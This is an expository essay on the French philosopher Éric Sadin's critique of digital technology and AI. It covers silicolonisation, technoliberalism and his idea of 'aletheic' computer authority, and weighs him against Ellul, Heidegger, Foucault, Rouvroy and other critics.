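# Éric Sadin on AI as a power that states the truth and directs action

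## Éric Sadin and French criticism of technology

Éric Sadin is a French writer and philosopher who has published books criticizing digital technology since 2009. He writes more for general readers than for academics, and he has a large following in France and Latin America.

Sadin's central claim is that the function of digital technology has changed. In an interview with the Argentine daily Página/12, which the Brazilian institute IHU (2020) republished in Portuguese, he dates the change to about 2010. Until then, people used computers to store, index and handle information. Since then, they have also used them to find out what is true, such as which road is fastest or which job applicant is best, and have acted on the answer. For Sadin, the danger is that people and institutions stop judging for themselves, which can happen without any machine acquiring goals of its own. He traces this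 reliance on computers to a Silicon Valley ideology that treats human beings as deficient and automated systems as the correction.

### Life and books

Sadin came to the subject from the arts. From 1999 to 2003 he was editor-in-chief of *éc/artS*, a journal on artistic practices and new technologies, and he published poetic as well as theoretical texts, according to *Éric Sadin* (2019), a biographical note from the Berlin arts centre HKW. Sources disagree about his birth year. *Éric Sadin*, a page from the Barcelona arts centre CCCB, gives his birthplace as Paris and his birth year as 1972, while *La filosofía de la técnica de Éric Sadin* (Pizarro Contreras, 2021) gives 1973 and a French library record for *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* (Sadin, 2025) gives 1967. In February 2025 he launched a "counter-summit" on AI in Paris while France was hosting the official one, according to the sheet for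 *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* from his publisher, L'Échappée (2025).

Sadin developed his argument over nine books. *Technocritique and its limits* (Sutherland, 2025), one of the few studies of Sadin in English, traces it through the four published between 2013 and 2018.

- *Surveillance globale* ("Global surveillance", 2009). Sadin starts from surveillance and what he calls new forms of control.
- *La Société de l'anticipation* ("The society of anticipation", 2011). He moves from watching people to predicting them, with the idea of a "precognitive web". The book came out two years before Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American spying.
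- *L'Humanité augmentée* ("Augmented humanity", 2013). Here he argues that people have given up part of their independence to "computational judgement". The essay won France's Hub Prize, according to CCCB Lab's *Éric Sadin*.
- *La Vie algorithmique* ("Algorithmic life", 2015). He describes a "regime of truth" with four components: gathering information, analysing it in real time, detecting significant correlations and interpreting phenomena automatically.
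- *La Silicolonisation du monde* ("The silicolonisation of the world", 2016). He adds a culprit. Silicolonisation is his word for the worldwide adoption of Silicon Valley's economic model and view of life, largely by the willing choice of those who adopt it.
- *L'Intelligence artificielle ou l'enjeu du siècle* ("Artificial intelligence, or what is at stake in this century", 2018). AI becomes the main subject. Sadin gives the name aletheic power to the authority that people grant digital systems to reveal how things really are, from *alētheia*, the Greek word for truth that Martin Heidegger read as unconcealment.
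- *L'Ère de l'individu tyran* ("The era of the tyrant individual", 2020). He turns from the systems to their users. As he explained to Ríos (2022) in an interview for the Argentine newspaper Perfil, his subject is the person who, after decades of disappointment and with a smartphone in hand, trusts only their own perception of things.
- *La Vie spectrale* ("Spectral life", 2023). He takes in the metaverse, meaning virtual worlds that people enter through headsets and avatars, and generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and sound.
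- *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* ("The desert of ourselves", 2025). He argues that since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 people have been handing over their most basic faculties, beginning with language. The last chapter calls for "a Luddism of our time".

Sadin often announces historic turning points. The subtitle of his 2011 book already referred to an "anthropological rupture", a break in what it is to be human. Yet according to a review of his latest book in À contretemps, he wrote in 2018 that AI was not such a rupture and served to "organise the end of politics". The idea of a rupture returns in L'Échappée's description of the 2025 book. Sutherland complains that so many breaks leave it unclear which is decisive. Delegation is a more reliable guide to Sadin's work. In Perfil's *Éric Sadin* (2026), an interview from November 2026, Jorge Fontevecchia sums up the latest book as a history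 in which people delegated first their physical strength, then cognitive tasks, and now their intellectual and creative faculties.

### Technocritique

The French term for this kind of writing is *technocritique*. Jean-Pierre Dupuy, an engineer and philosopher, popularised the word in 1975 as the name of a book series he edited for the publisher Seuil. François Jarrige's *Technocritiques* (2016) is a history of the tradition, from the refusal of machines to protests against modern technoscience.

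The label covers a great many people since the eighteenth century, who share only a scepticism towards the idea of technological progress. Sutherland counts Lewis Mumford, Siegfried Giedion and Ivan Illich among the earlier ones. In French, the label also covers recent English-language authors such as Neil Postman, Sherry Turkle, Evgeny Morozov and Shoshana Zuboff. The tradition's French opponents include Régis Debray, who founded a rival school that studies how cultures transmit ideas. He mocked the tradition's authors for putting technology on trial "before the Court of Spirit".

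Writers under the same label can disagree about what is wrong. In May 2022 the Spanish newspaper El País credited Sadin with having written for years about what Zuboff later named "surveillance capitalism", an economy that lives off the tracking of behaviour. That same month, in his interview with Ríos, Sadin rejected Zuboff's term. He said that surveillance means collecting information for disciplinary control, which only states do, whereas digital firms want to become part of people's daily conduct and direct it, generally with their consent. He proposed the description of a capitalism that administers "our well-being". His definition of surveillance is narrow, and plenty of people would still use the word for what these firms do. But his objection shows that he is worried about services that people welcome and whose advice they follow, and stronger privacy law would do little about those.

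### Ellul's *la technique*, and what Sadin does with it

The central figure of technocritique is Jacques Ellul, a sociologist and Protestant theologian. He published *La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle* in 1954, and it appeared in English ten years later as *The Technological Society*. Ellul used *la technique* to refer to a logic, not to machines. Someone following this logic takes a purpose as given, finds the most efficient method by measurement and calculation, and applies it. Factories, offices and schools can all run on this logic. English has no exact equivalent for the term, and translators choose between "technique", "technics" and "technology".

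Ellul thought that the logic of technique was self-augmenting. Each efficient method creates both opportunities and needs for others, so the whole grows without anyone steering it. The purposes are settled in advance, and people work on the means without asking whether the result is good or evil. The same logic applies everywhere, in work as in private relationships, and whatever is spontaneous or unsystematic must either become a procedure or disappear. In a line that Pizarro Contreras quotes, Ellul called technique autonomous, first of all from economics and politics.

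Sadin acknowledges his debt to Ellul in the title of his 2018 book, which replaces "technique" in Ellul's title with "artificial intelligence". He also adopts Ellul's framework. His "universal technical principle", which he believes is spreading into every part of life, has the same features as Ellul's single logic. He shares Ellul's sense of sacrilege but not his religion. Ellul held that technique strips the world of everything sacred and then attracts the reverence people can no longer place elsewhere. Sadin sees machines that imitate human beings as close to profane.

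Ellul had even described the authority of computers. In *Le Système technicien* (1977), he wrote that the computer's encoded picture of the world comes to seem truer than the world people live in, and that pointing out one of its laughable errors does not discredit the whole picture. This is very close to what Sadin calls aletheic power, and it counts against his claim that such authority began around 2010. Sadin can fairly say that the authority reaches much further now. Few people consulted a computer about anything in 1977, while drivers today can get the same kind of verdict from a navigation app such as Waze on an ordinary trip home.

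The larger change Sadin makes to Ellul's account is to hold companies and an ideology responsible for technique, which in Ellul has no author. Ríos, who calls Sadin Ellul's spiritual heir, finds this change clear from *La Silicolonisation du monde* onwards, where Sadin studies digital devices together with the economic and political setting that produces them. Pizarro Contreras goes further, arguing that by tying technique to the history of liberalism, Sadin stops treating it as a separate entity at all. Refusing technique would be little more than a gesture if it grew by itself, but if companies chose this course, with help from politicians and a large part of the scientific world, other people can choose against them. Sadin therefore calls for concrete refusals in work, education and law.

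Sadin also judges older machines less harshly than Ellul did. In the Perfil interview, he says that until the 1950s much of technology worked as a prosthesis, letting people move faster or lift heavier loads without denying what human beings are. He blames industrial machinery for turning workers into something like robots, but says many of the same devices also increased people's power to act. Ellul, writing in 1954, already saw a single inhuman logic operating throughout society.

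Unlike Ellul, Sadin names a culprit, so he has to show that competing firms pursue something in common, which Sutherland doubts. He also has a second explanation, which is in tension with the first. Pizarro Contreras, summarising the 2018 book, describes an unconscious drive to escape uncertainty and pain through perfect order, running from Pythagoras's belief in number to Hobbes's *Leviathan* and Laplace's mathematics. À contretemps quotes a passage from the same book in which Sadin traces AI to a "fundamental anxiety" about having to decide and possibly being wrong. Silicon Valley cannot have caused an anxiety that old. The two explanations are compatible if the firms sell relief from a discomfort they did not create, and this is probably the fairest way to read him. But in that case the demand would remain even if the firms disappeared, and a campaign against a handful of companies would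 not be enough.

Günther Anders, another early technocritic, used the term "Promethean shame" in 1956 for what people feel when they compare themselves with the things they have made, find the things superior and try to become more like them. Sadin thinks confidence has since replaced this shame, because people now delegate decisions in the belief that their lives will keep getting better.

### Readers in France, Latin America and the English-speaking world

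In France, Sadin is known mainly through the press. He contributes to Le Monde and Libération, and Sutherland quotes a 2022 study by Henry Jones and Brian Sudlow that found him to be Silicon Valley's "most outspoken and most frequently cited critic" in the French news media. Libération (2025) introduced him as a prophet of doom to some and a far-sighted whistle-blower to others. About a decade earlier, the researcher Thibault Le Texier had described him in a review as "more declamatory than argumentative". His books sell well for a small radical press, but L'Échappée has given conflicting figures. In one version of its publicity sheet, the publisher claims that each of his books has sold more than 15,000 copies, while in another it claims that number for only three of them.

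His standing in the Spanish-speaking world is higher still. The Buenos Aires house Caja Negra has published six of the nine books in Spanish, from *La humanidad aumentada* in 2017 to *El desierto de nosotros mismos* in 2026, according to its catalogue page for the latter. Carmona (2020), interviewing him for the Argentine newspaper Clarín, reported that critics and the public had received the first two enthusiastically. Two years later, Clarín wrote that he filled auditoriums and that students were writing theses on his work. That later report comes from press quotations that L'Échappée selected for its own publicity, but there is also independent evidence of his standing. Andrada-Zurita (2023), in *La inteligencia artificial o el desafío del siglo*, reviewed the Spanish edition of the 2018 book for a Chilean academic journal, and Arroyo (2025), in *Éric Sadin y la inteligencia artificial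 como desafío mayor de la contemporaneidad*, reviewed it for an academic journal of architecture and urban culture. In November 2026 he returned to Buenos Aires as the international guest of a colloquium on technology. Fernández Irusta (2026), in *Éric Sadin*, reported his attack there on adults who abandon their children to generative AI.

English-language scholars have written little about Sadin. One likely reason is that the French writing on technology that reaches English readers tends to be academic philosophy, such as the work of Bernard Stiegler, and Sadin does not write in that style. Another is that he defends a humanism that many theorists in English-speaking universities oppose. Sutherland knew of only one substantial discussion of Sadin in English before his own article. It appeared in Mark Hansen's *Feed-Forward* (2015) and dealt with *La Société de l'anticipation*, a book Sadin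 wrote before AI became his main subject.

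## Silicolonisation: how Silicon Valley's model spread

Sadin makes his case against the technology companies at length in *La Silicolonisation du monde* (2016), whose title joins "silicon" and "colonisation". In his sense, a country is silicolonised when its leaders treat the Californian data economy as the measure of a healthy economy and set out to reproduce it at home, not when its people buy American phones. *World Siliconization*, an English extract from the book, contrasts this with historical colonisation, in which one power took territory by force to exploit its resources and labour. Silicolonisation involves no invasion, and the will to adopt the model comes from inside the country, so Sadin calls the impulse "self-colonizing".

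These countries adopt both a way of doing business and a belief. Firms record as much of people's lives as they can and use the records to sell services. They justify this by saying that the world, including human beings, is full of defects that technology can repair.

Sadin calls the economic side technoliberalism. Liberal economies have always looked for new markets, but companies once had no way to profit from much of what people did in private. Sensors and automated analysis remove that limit, so any gesture can become a source of profit. In *La silicolonización del mundo*, a review of the Spanish edition, Negro (2019) quotes Sadin's description of the data economy as "the integral economy of integral life". In a Clarín interview that IHU (2018) republished in Portuguese, Sadin gave the everyday example of a system that tells you that you have dandruff and recommends a shampoo.

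### From the counterculture to connected objects

Sadin tells the history of Silicon Valley as a series of hopes that business took over. He begins with Frederick Terman, a Stanford engineer who in the 1930s urged young engineers to found their own companies. He treats the 1960s as the decisive period, and Pizarro Contreras follows this part of the book closely. Young people in San Francisco, angry about the Vietnam War and the American way of life, tried out other ways of living, with psychedelic drugs and music. Sadin places this movement's high point in the 1967 Summer of Love. Meanwhile, Clark Kerr, who led the University of California, promoted the "multiversity", which would train specialists for the military-industrial complex and build a "knowledge industry". Internal conflicts wore out the counterculture. Sadin marks its end with a fatal stabbing at a Rolling Stones concert at Altamont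 in late 1969 and Jimi Hendrix's death from an overdose in 1970.

The desire for freedom then moved into computing, where it changed from a collective, revolutionary desire into an individual one, to free oneself with a machine of one's own. Apple's Macintosh represents this stage, although Sadin considers it a commercial failure. In the Clarín interview, he recalls that people expected connected machines to bring a more democratic and decentralised society, and underestimated how easily the market could take them over. He speaks of a rhetorical and ideological "coup d'État" by technicians and engineers.

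The "net economy" of internet companies emerged in the 1990s and ended in a stock market crash. In the early 2000s managers tried to profit from their employees' knowledge and creativity, with disappointing results. The attacks of 11 September 2001 and the wars that followed then turned industry towards national security, and Google, still a young firm, helped lead the large-scale collection of data from internet communications.

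After the smartphone arrived in 2007, an economy of apps and data took shape, and companies could send each user personalised offers. Sensors then spread to other objects. By 2018 Sadin was listing cars, cameras, bathroom scales and mirrors among the things that record their users. AI completes the sequence because it interprets all these records as they come in. In the Página/12 interview that IHU republished, Sadin said that between 2015 and 2020 AI became a worldwide *doxa*, a belief that hardly anyone questions, and that governments and firms treated it as an inescapable economic horizon.

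Parts of this history are disputed. In *L'avenir du technofascisme* (2026), an interview with two French journalists, Hadjadji and Tesquet, Nastasia Hadjadji argues that the Californian computing counterculture was permissive about drugs and morals but hostile to economic regulation from the start, and that its members read Ayn Rand. If so, the market changed the counterculture less than Sadin thinks. Pizarro Contreras points out that AI also depended on portable devices and greater storage capacity, which engineers developed to solve narrow problems without any long-term plan. The French teaching site Melchior starts its chronology of the Valley's industries with radio in the 1910s, half a century before the hippies. The counterculture probably explains the Valley's language of liberation better than its technology.

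### Technoliberalism and three neighbouring terms

Neoliberalism is the closest older term to technoliberalism. Neoliberal governments extended competition into fields such as health and education, and expected individuals to behave like small businesses, weighing costs and choosing for themselves. Under technoliberalism, the individual no longer chooses. Sadin describes a "superior computational being" that steers each person towards the best available option, which is usually something to buy. He also dates technoliberalism later, as a higher stage that left behind the "age of access" of the 1980s and 1990s, when the aim was to get people connected.

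Californian libertarians want as little government as possible. Louis Rossetto, the founder of Wired magazine, said, "I think politics are a mistake", as quoted in Telos' *The dark side of the Californian dream*. *Afterlives of the Californian Ideology* (Hepp, Schmitz and Schneider, 2023) notes that critics have attacked such beliefs under the label "Californian Ideology" for about thirty years. Sadin was therefore not the first to find an ideology in Silicon Valley.

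Sadin uses a separate word, technolibertarianism, for what libertarian politics becomes once algorithms do the organising. Its supporters still want to escape politics, which Sadin defines as people's free capacity to decide together while disagreeing, and they would replace it with automated management. A doctrine of individual freedom therefore ends up making the individual's decision unnecessary. Sadin connects this with Hannah Arendt's idea that totalitarian regimes suppress spontaneity, and Negro considers it the book's most significant contribution. Technoliberalism does not require such hostility to government, and in France the state pays for it.

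Technoliberalism is closer to Zuboff's surveillance capitalism than Sadin's objection to the word "surveillance" suggests. In a 2017 interview with the Argentine newspaper Río Negro, republished by IHU (2017), he described firms gathering ever more detailed knowledge of behaviour to sell to companies around the world, which also fits Zuboff's account. The two still differ in scope, since Zuboff writes about firms that profit from predicting and influencing behaviour, whereas Sadin is just as interested in a warehouse or a personnel department that buys an automated system to manage its own staff.

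### How the model spreads without conquest

According to Sadin, two groups spread the model abroad. The first is made up of persuaders: industrialists, most economists, universities, think tanks, lobbyists and TED speakers. The second, which he considers more important, is the political class. He argues that elected leaders and senior officials, on the left and the right, have taken a leading role alongside the industrialists and are building the spirit of Silicon Valley into public institutions. He therefore rejects the common complaint that politicians do not understand technology.

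Governments typically try to create a "valley" of their own. Since the mid-2000s, governments on every continent have helped finance industrial parks and incubators, which support new firms and connect them with investors and researchers. Public bodies usually do this in partnership with businesses, and expert committees award official labels to the results.

Silicon Valley's name has value in itself. Jones and Sudlow (2022), in *A contemporary history of Silicon Valley as global heterotopia*, searched 381 million words of French newspaper articles from 2014 to 2019 and found 6,197 mentions of Silicon Valley. In 235 of them, the name referred to somewhere else, as in "the Chinese Silicon Valley". The same search for Venice, another popular comparison, found only 40 such uses. They also cite a website that lists 79 nicknames for 105 places, including Silicon Fen and Silicon Wadi. These comparisons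 do not prove that the places have copied California's economy, and Jones and Sudlow suggest that people often use the name to create an impression of power that does not exist yet. Still, promoters probably would not borrow the name so often if the Valley had not become a standard of success, as Sadin claims.

Sadin thinks the start-up, a young, fast-growing firm, has become the model for everyone, including public bodies. In a passage that Pizarro Contreras quotes, he compares it to a pretty little animal that seems friendly at birth but tries to crush all competition once it grows. He also says that it creates few jobs and that its youthful atmosphere hides how insecure they are. The sociologist Marion Flécher gives a calmer account in *Le Monde des start-up*, which an entrepreneurship adviser summarises in Startup-Book's *Silicon Valley and Europe*. She writes that Silicon Valley introduced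 small project teams, new dress codes and new incentives along with its inventions, and so changed people's idea of what a company is.

Talk of "disruption", meaning an innovation that overturns an existing trade, adds urgency. If a newcomer could do this to any trade at any moment, waiting looks more dangerous than adopting, and an official can call a new technology necessary before anyone has shown that it is useful. Sadin quotes an executive of Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, as saying "It is necessary to adapt to whatever Silicon Valley does". He argues that no industrial movement has ever relied so heavily on conjecture and so little on established results. Optimistic forecasts come first and help new ventures win support, while sceptics end up on the margins.

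### France as an example

Sadin criticises France, his own country, most harshly. French presidents had long been curious about the San Francisco area. Charles de Gaulle visited in 1960, Georges Pompidou in 1970 and François Mitterrand in 1984. Jones and Sudlow date the real obsession from Nicolas Sarkozy's presidency, which began in 2007. The government created Bpifrance in 2012 and soon afterwards La French Tech, a label for start-ups and the places that support them. Its logo is a red cockerel, which Sadin finds stiff, ungainly and out of date. He writes that a cockerel will never turn into an eagle and that the eagle will eventually eat it.

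According to Startup-Book, Flécher found that the state remains the main funder of French start-ups, with two billion euros of direct investment through Bpifrance. Business angels, private individuals who back young firms, invested only €41 million in 2015 and €142.5 million in 2023, still less than half the British figure. This supports Sadin's claim that politicians lead the spread of Silicon Valley's model and do not merely give in to it.

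French ministers could answer that they wanted to compete with California, not submit to it. Sadin anticipates this reply, saying that every country adds a "local tonality" but the underlying structure stays the same. His answer is too convenient, because if buying from Silicon Valley and trying to beat it both count as colonisation, a country can only be independent by giving up the data economy. That may well be what Sadin wants, but then he objects to the data economy wherever it comes from.

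AI policy has followed a similar course, as the essayist Irénée Regnauld shows in *La sommation technologique* ("The technological summons", La Fabrique, 2026). In April 2024 the French prime minister, Gabriel Attal, used the word "simplification" twenty-four times, by Regnauld's count, in a speech on bringing AI into public administration. In February 2025 President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion, most of it private money, for new data centres in France. The next day, at the Paris AI summit, the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, told world leaders that nothing should slow AI down, least of all European regulation. Observers described the audience as frozen. Regnauld thinks they made too much of the confrontation, because everyone in the room already agreed on digitising everything, whatever the consequences.

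By January 2026 the pressure no longer came only from above. The French were among the world's most active users of generative AI, and in Bordeaux even a green city government was backing an enormous data centre. For Regnauld, this rules out much of the criticism that assumes such systems do not work. Sadin's remark about conjecture was fair enough in 2016 but is now dated for the same reason.

Regnauld also disagrees with the emphasis on American "colonisation", because it lets people believe that the problem comes from elsewhere when France has its own politicians and investors who want the same thing. His remedies are more institutional than Sadin's. He wants trade unions, public services and local authorities to help decide what to digitise and what to leave alone, and he wants digital infrastructure put under democratic control. Negro had already complained that Sadin treats citizens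 as mere consumers by asking them not to buy certain products.

### The coalition of four and the word "technofascism"

In October 2025 Sadin told Libération that a coalition of interests between four parties was responsible. In his account, technology firms develop the systems for profit, and politicians support them because they imagine digital innovation as the bright future of capitalism. Companies and public institutions use them to cut costs, and billions of individuals find that they make life easier and provide constant distraction. Sadin had not listed users in the alliance he described in 2018, which included industry, political leaders, much of the scientific world and various interest groups. But he had already accused ordinary people of a "guilty innocence" in the Río Negro interview, because they let these technologies into their lives without defending the principles at stake.

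Sadin offered the coalition as an alternative to the idea of "technofascism", a word that has been fashionable in France since Donald Trump returned to power. Pajot (2025), writing for the French research institute Ifri, observed that Silicon Valley's most radical figures had risen spectacularly along with Trump. Sadin finds the word "technofascism" astonishingly simplistic. He says fascism dates from a century ago and involves authoritarian rule and the imposition of a single order, so it has nothing to do with an arrangement that so many people enter for their own reasons. He thinks it is childish to point at the "big bad wolves" of tech.

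*Apocalypse Nerds* (2025), by Hadjadji and Tesquet, describes entrepreneurs and ideologues who want to replace democratic government with private forms of sovereignty. Their main example is the investor Peter Thiel, whose surveillance company Palantir now works at almost every level of the American government. They argue that members of the movement share few principles but have common enemies, such as democratic institutions and international law. One of their interviewers, Jean-Louis Missika, objected that Thiel and his fellow investor Marc Andreessen are a minority in Silicon Valley and that other executives rallied to Trump out of pragmatism. Tesquet replied that Trump's nationalist allies distrust Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg for this pragmatism, but regard Thiel as a genuine ideologue.

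The two accounts largely answer different questions. Hadjadji and Tesquet explain who has gained power in Washington, while Sadin explains why people in Lyon or Buenos Aires use the same services whoever is president. But Sadin's coalition does not include the police. Regnauld, who devotes a chapter to "technofascism" in its French form, notes that American immigration agents use facial recognition on their phones in the street every day, and that French police have used similar tools illegally. The people they scan have not joined a coalition or accepted the technology because it is convenient.

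### Do rival firms share a purpose?

Sutherland objects that Sadin credits the industry with far too much unity. In 2018 Sadin wrote that the "implacable alliance" he describes was working towards "the rapid eradication of the principles upon which we are founded". Sutherland instead sees competing and often cynical motives, the pursuit of profit and monopoly, and a great deal of chance. He adds that Sadin takes entrepreneurs' boasts at face value, so his criticism ends up close to their publicity. Fieldwork also points to disunity. In *Jobs, Bezos, Musk et les autres*, Abélès (2023) reviews a study by the sociologist Olivier Alexandre, who observed and interviewed people in Silicon Valley between 2015 and 2022. Abélès reports that behind the image of the entrepreneur in a hoodie are workers in often ferocious competition.

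Sadin can reply that his account already includes rivalry. The start-up he describes wants to crush its competitors, and each of the four parties he identifies wants something different. Firms can compete for customers and still agree that more of life should pass through their systems, much as rival carmakers all want more roads. Regnauld also denies that the industry is an ideological bloc, but finds this kind of agreement between Washington and Paris despite their quarrel.

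The reply works, but it requires Sadin to give up the claim of a common purpose and keep only that of a common direction. If profit, savings and convenience are enough to produce the result, nobody has to believe in Silicon Valley's philosophy, and the ideology that fills so much of the 2016 book becomes more a justification than a cause. Hadjadji takes this view of Thiel, whose biblical references she regards as cover for a strategy of financial conquest.

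### Is it colonisation if people choose it?

The French have made this accusation before. Jones and Sudlow recall that Le Monde coined "coca-colonisation" in 1949. By then, French governments had already decided to modernise the country with the help of American dollars. Then as now, critics described as conquest something that French leaders had asked for. The obvious objection to calling this colonisation is that colonised peoples faced armies, while French voters elect their governments and users choose to download apps.

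Sadin concedes that people want Silicon Valley's model. Dalponte (2019), in *Oro digital en el capitalismo tardío*, sums up his thesis as colonisation through desire and aspiration, which people experience as a burning wish to belong. Sadin calls the model terribly seductive because it is comfortable and efficient, saves time and costs nothing to use. He still calls its spread "colonisation" because of what people lose. He draws on Frantz Fanon, the psychiatrist and theorist of decolonisation, who linked colonial rule to mental illness through the forms of dispossession it caused. Sadin sees two kinds of dispossession today. Societies lose the power to deliberate about a change that their leaders present as inevitable, and individuals lose the autonomy of their judgment, because the business model depends on neutralising their ability to decide freely.

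The point about deliberation is more convincing than the one about the loss of judgment. People can choose an app without choosing everything that comes with silicolonisation. In the Río Negro interview, Sadin mentions state schools that went digital through direct contracts with companies such as IBM, with no prior study of the effects. Pupils do not choose these contracts. The point about judgment concerns what these services do to people's minds, so it needs evidence that the comparison with colonialism cannot supply.

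Sadin weakens his position by describing the desire for Silicon Valley as a new mental illness, "psycho-siliconism". If wanting the model is a symptom, nobody's choice can count as evidence against his theory. He could drop the diagnosis and keep his complaint about schools, which requires only that officials acted hastily and claimed they had to.

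## Systems that state the truth: the aletheic claim

Sadin's complaint that people are losing their judgment depends on his claim that computers no longer just store and handle information. He writes in his 2018 book that digital technology now also has the role of "automatically disclosing the import of situations of all kinds" (Sutherland's translation). A watch does this when it measures its wearer's pulse and reports an irregular heartbeat, whereas a library catalogue only helps a reader find a book on heart disease.

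In an article for Página/12 that February, Sadin (2018) called this a change in the status of digital technologies. He wrote that some computer systems now have the vocation of stating the truth, then corrected himself to say that we give them this vocation. The correction is important because it implies that a program has aletheic power only while people treat its findings as settled. Sadin is less careful later in the article, where he writes that AI is destined to impose its law on human affairs, as if people did not have to grant it that power.

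### The four axioms and a medical scan

In *La Vie algorithmique*, Sadin calls the four components of the "regime of truth" "cardinal axioms", but they are steps in a process: a system gathers information, analyses it in real time, detects correlations and interprets the result automatically. A program that looks for breast cancer in mammograms goes through all four. This is a hard case for Sadin because the benefit to patients is obvious. In his article he mentions medical diagnosis only in passing, as one of the advantages people list while they overlook their growing submission to their own machines.

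Information gathering begins when the X-ray machine records the breast as a grid of brightness values. The developers have already collected thousands of older mammograms, along with records of which women turned out to have cancer. They chose what to include, and may have left out a woman's own description of a lump she felt.

The program then analyses the new image almost at once. This speed makes little difference in routine screening, where nobody has to act within the hour. It matters far more when doctors suspect a stroke, because brain tissue is dying while they wait. In those cases, a fast finding also leaves doctors less time to question it.

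The program learns these correlations in training, when developers adjust it until its scores match the known outcomes of the older images. It comes to link certain patterns of brightness with cancer without any theory of why they go together. Some of these patterns may be too faint for a radiologist to notice. Sadin has this sort of thing in mind when he writes of systems that reveal "dimensions previously concealed from our awareness". Other patterns may be linked to cancer only by accident. For example, if one hospital treats sicker patients and its machines leave a faint mark on every image, the program may learn to associate the mark with cancer.

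Finally, the program turns the pattern into a score and labels the scan "suspicious" if the score is above a threshold that someone chose. A lower threshold catches more cancers but alarms more healthy women, so the finding depends partly on a human decision about which mistake is worse. A doctor who sees only the word "suspicious" cannot tell what that decision was.

A hospital could run all four steps every day and ignore the results. The axioms explain how a system arrives at a finding, but not why anyone accepts it. Acceptance depends on the hospital's rules, such as whether a radiologist reads the image first and who signs the report.

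### What Sadin takes from Heidegger

Heidegger read *alētheia* as unconcealment to explain what underlies the usual view of truth, that a statement is true if it matches the facts. On this view, "this lump is malignant" is true if the lump is malignant. Heidegger called this correctness and thought that a thing must already have shown itself as a thing of some kind before anyone can say anything correct about it. A forest can show itself as a supply of timber or as a sacred place, and people will make different correct statements about it in each case.

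In *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954), Heidegger argued that technology is a way of revealing things. The Rhine is a source of water power to the engineers of a hydroelectric plant, but something else in a poem. He feared that the technological way of revealing would displace all the others, until people no longer noticed that it was only one of several. Humanity would then lose access to what he called, in the translation Sutherland quotes, "a more primal truth".

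Sadin seldom cites Heidegger directly, but Sutherland considers the debt unmistakable because Sadin describes alētheia as *dévoilement*, or unveiling. Sadin uses the concept loosely, however. His 2018 article defines alētheia as the reality of phenomena as opposed to their appearances, which is closer to Plato than to Heidegger, for whom things are unconcealed in the way they appear. Sadin also writes that the systems state the "supposedly exact state of things", and Arroyo explains the "true" here as what is certain, precise and correct. Heidegger distinguished this kind of correctness from alētheia. A strict Heideggerian would say the unveiling happened when medicine began to treat the body as a set of measurable patterns, not when a mammogram was later read correctly.

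Sadin is closer to Heidegger when he writes about experience. In *La Silicolonisation du monde*, he fears that the "infinite richness" of the senses will shrink until people know the real "only through the prism of pixels". This is a simpler form of Heidegger's concern about crowding-out, and it would worry Sadin even if every finding on the screen were correct. But it is separate from his complaint about the systems' authority, and "aletheic" works better as a name for that authority than as a Heideggerian concept.

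### Accuracy, belief, authority and reality

When Sadin writes that systems have the power to reveal the truth, he could mean that they are accurate, that people believe them, that institutions give their findings official force, or that the systems determine what counts as real. Any of these can be true without the others.

MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics, did about as well as specialists in tests, but doctors never used it in routine care, so its accuracy gave it no power over anyone. Conversely, some people believe horoscopes, although they predict nothing.

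People can follow an official authority without believing it. The Belgian legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy gives an example in *The Digital Regime of Truth* (Rouvroy and Stiegler, 2016), the English version of a public exchange with the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler. A judge is deciding whether to release a prisoner early, and software has estimated the risk of another offence. A judge who releases the prisoner against the software's recommendation takes personal responsibility if the prisoner offends again, so following the recommendation is safer, even for a judge who thinks the estimate is worthless.

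Deciding what counts as real is a stronger power. Pizarro Contreras imagines software that reads the faces in an audience and calculates who is willing to talk to the speaker. If the software treats a cheerful expression as the sign of willingness, someone who feels cheerful but does not show it will count as unwilling. The speaker then never approaches this person, and so never discovers the mistake. The law has this power too. Rouvroy points out that a legal rule makes a confession count as true in court, whatever actually happened.

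Sadin's argument about the loss of judgment requires either that people believe the system or that it has official authority. Either can lead someone to stop examining a question, even if the system is inaccurate, which may be why he so often adds the word "supposedly". His case is stronger for official authority, because it also affects people who do not believe the system, such as an applicant whom a bank rejects because of a score. Only his larger claim, that the real itself is disappearing, requires systems to decide what counts as real. They do so in some places, mostly where nobody can compare their findings with anything else.

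### Foucault's regime of truth

The phrase "regime of truth" comes from Michel Foucault, who began using it in the mid-1970s. "Truth is a thing of this world", he said, meaning that every society has its own arrangements for producing it, though he was not claiming that societies make up the facts. He wanted to know which kinds of statement a society accepts as true, how it separates true statements from false ones, which techniques it trusts and who has the standing to say what is true. Deere, in a reference entry on truth in Foucault's work, adds the question of what a person loses by living within such a regime.

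With his four axioms, Sadin answers only Foucault's question about techniques. Foucault's other questions show how much can stay the same when the technique changes. If a program marks a mammogram as suspicious, but a biopsy still settles whether the woman has cancer and a licensed doctor still makes the diagnosis, the hospital has a new instrument within an old regime. If the hospital lets the program clear normal images that no doctor ever sees, some of the standing to say what is true has moved from the doctor to the program. Foucault's questions therefore offer a test of Sadin's claim, and the result will vary from one hospital to another.

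This variety counts against the idea of a single new regime. In *The Concept of Truth Regime*, Weir (2008) criticises Foucault's followers for assuming that truth in modern societies is always scientific, or close to it, and always strengthens power. She argues that several kinds of truth coexist and sometimes compete for dominance. Rouvroy similarly holds that law establishes truth quite differently from statistics or physics. If they are right, Sadin has to show, field by field, that the digital kind is displacing the others, and not only describe how it works.

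Foucault also changed what he meant by the phrase. Lorenzini (2015), in *What is a "Regime of Truth"?*, traces his use of it from 1975 to 1980 and finds that the later lectures put the individual subject at its centre. Foucault was by then interested in truths that people have to produce about themselves, as in a confession. Whether data systems form a regime of truth depends partly on whether one uses the earlier or the later meaning.

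### Rouvroy and Berns: government by correlation

Two years before *La Vie algorithmique*, Rouvroy and Berns (2013) wrote of a "new regime of digital truth" in *Gouvernementalité algorithmique et perspectives d'émancipation*. Their term, algorithmic governmentality, adapts "governmentality", Foucault's word for the ways authorities direct people's conduct through knowledge and institutions. In the algorithmic kind, the knowledge comes from automated statistics. Rouvroy and Berns divide the process into stages that closely resemble Sadin's: computers collect masses of unsorted data, then search them for correlations, and organisations use the resulting profiles to predict what people will do.

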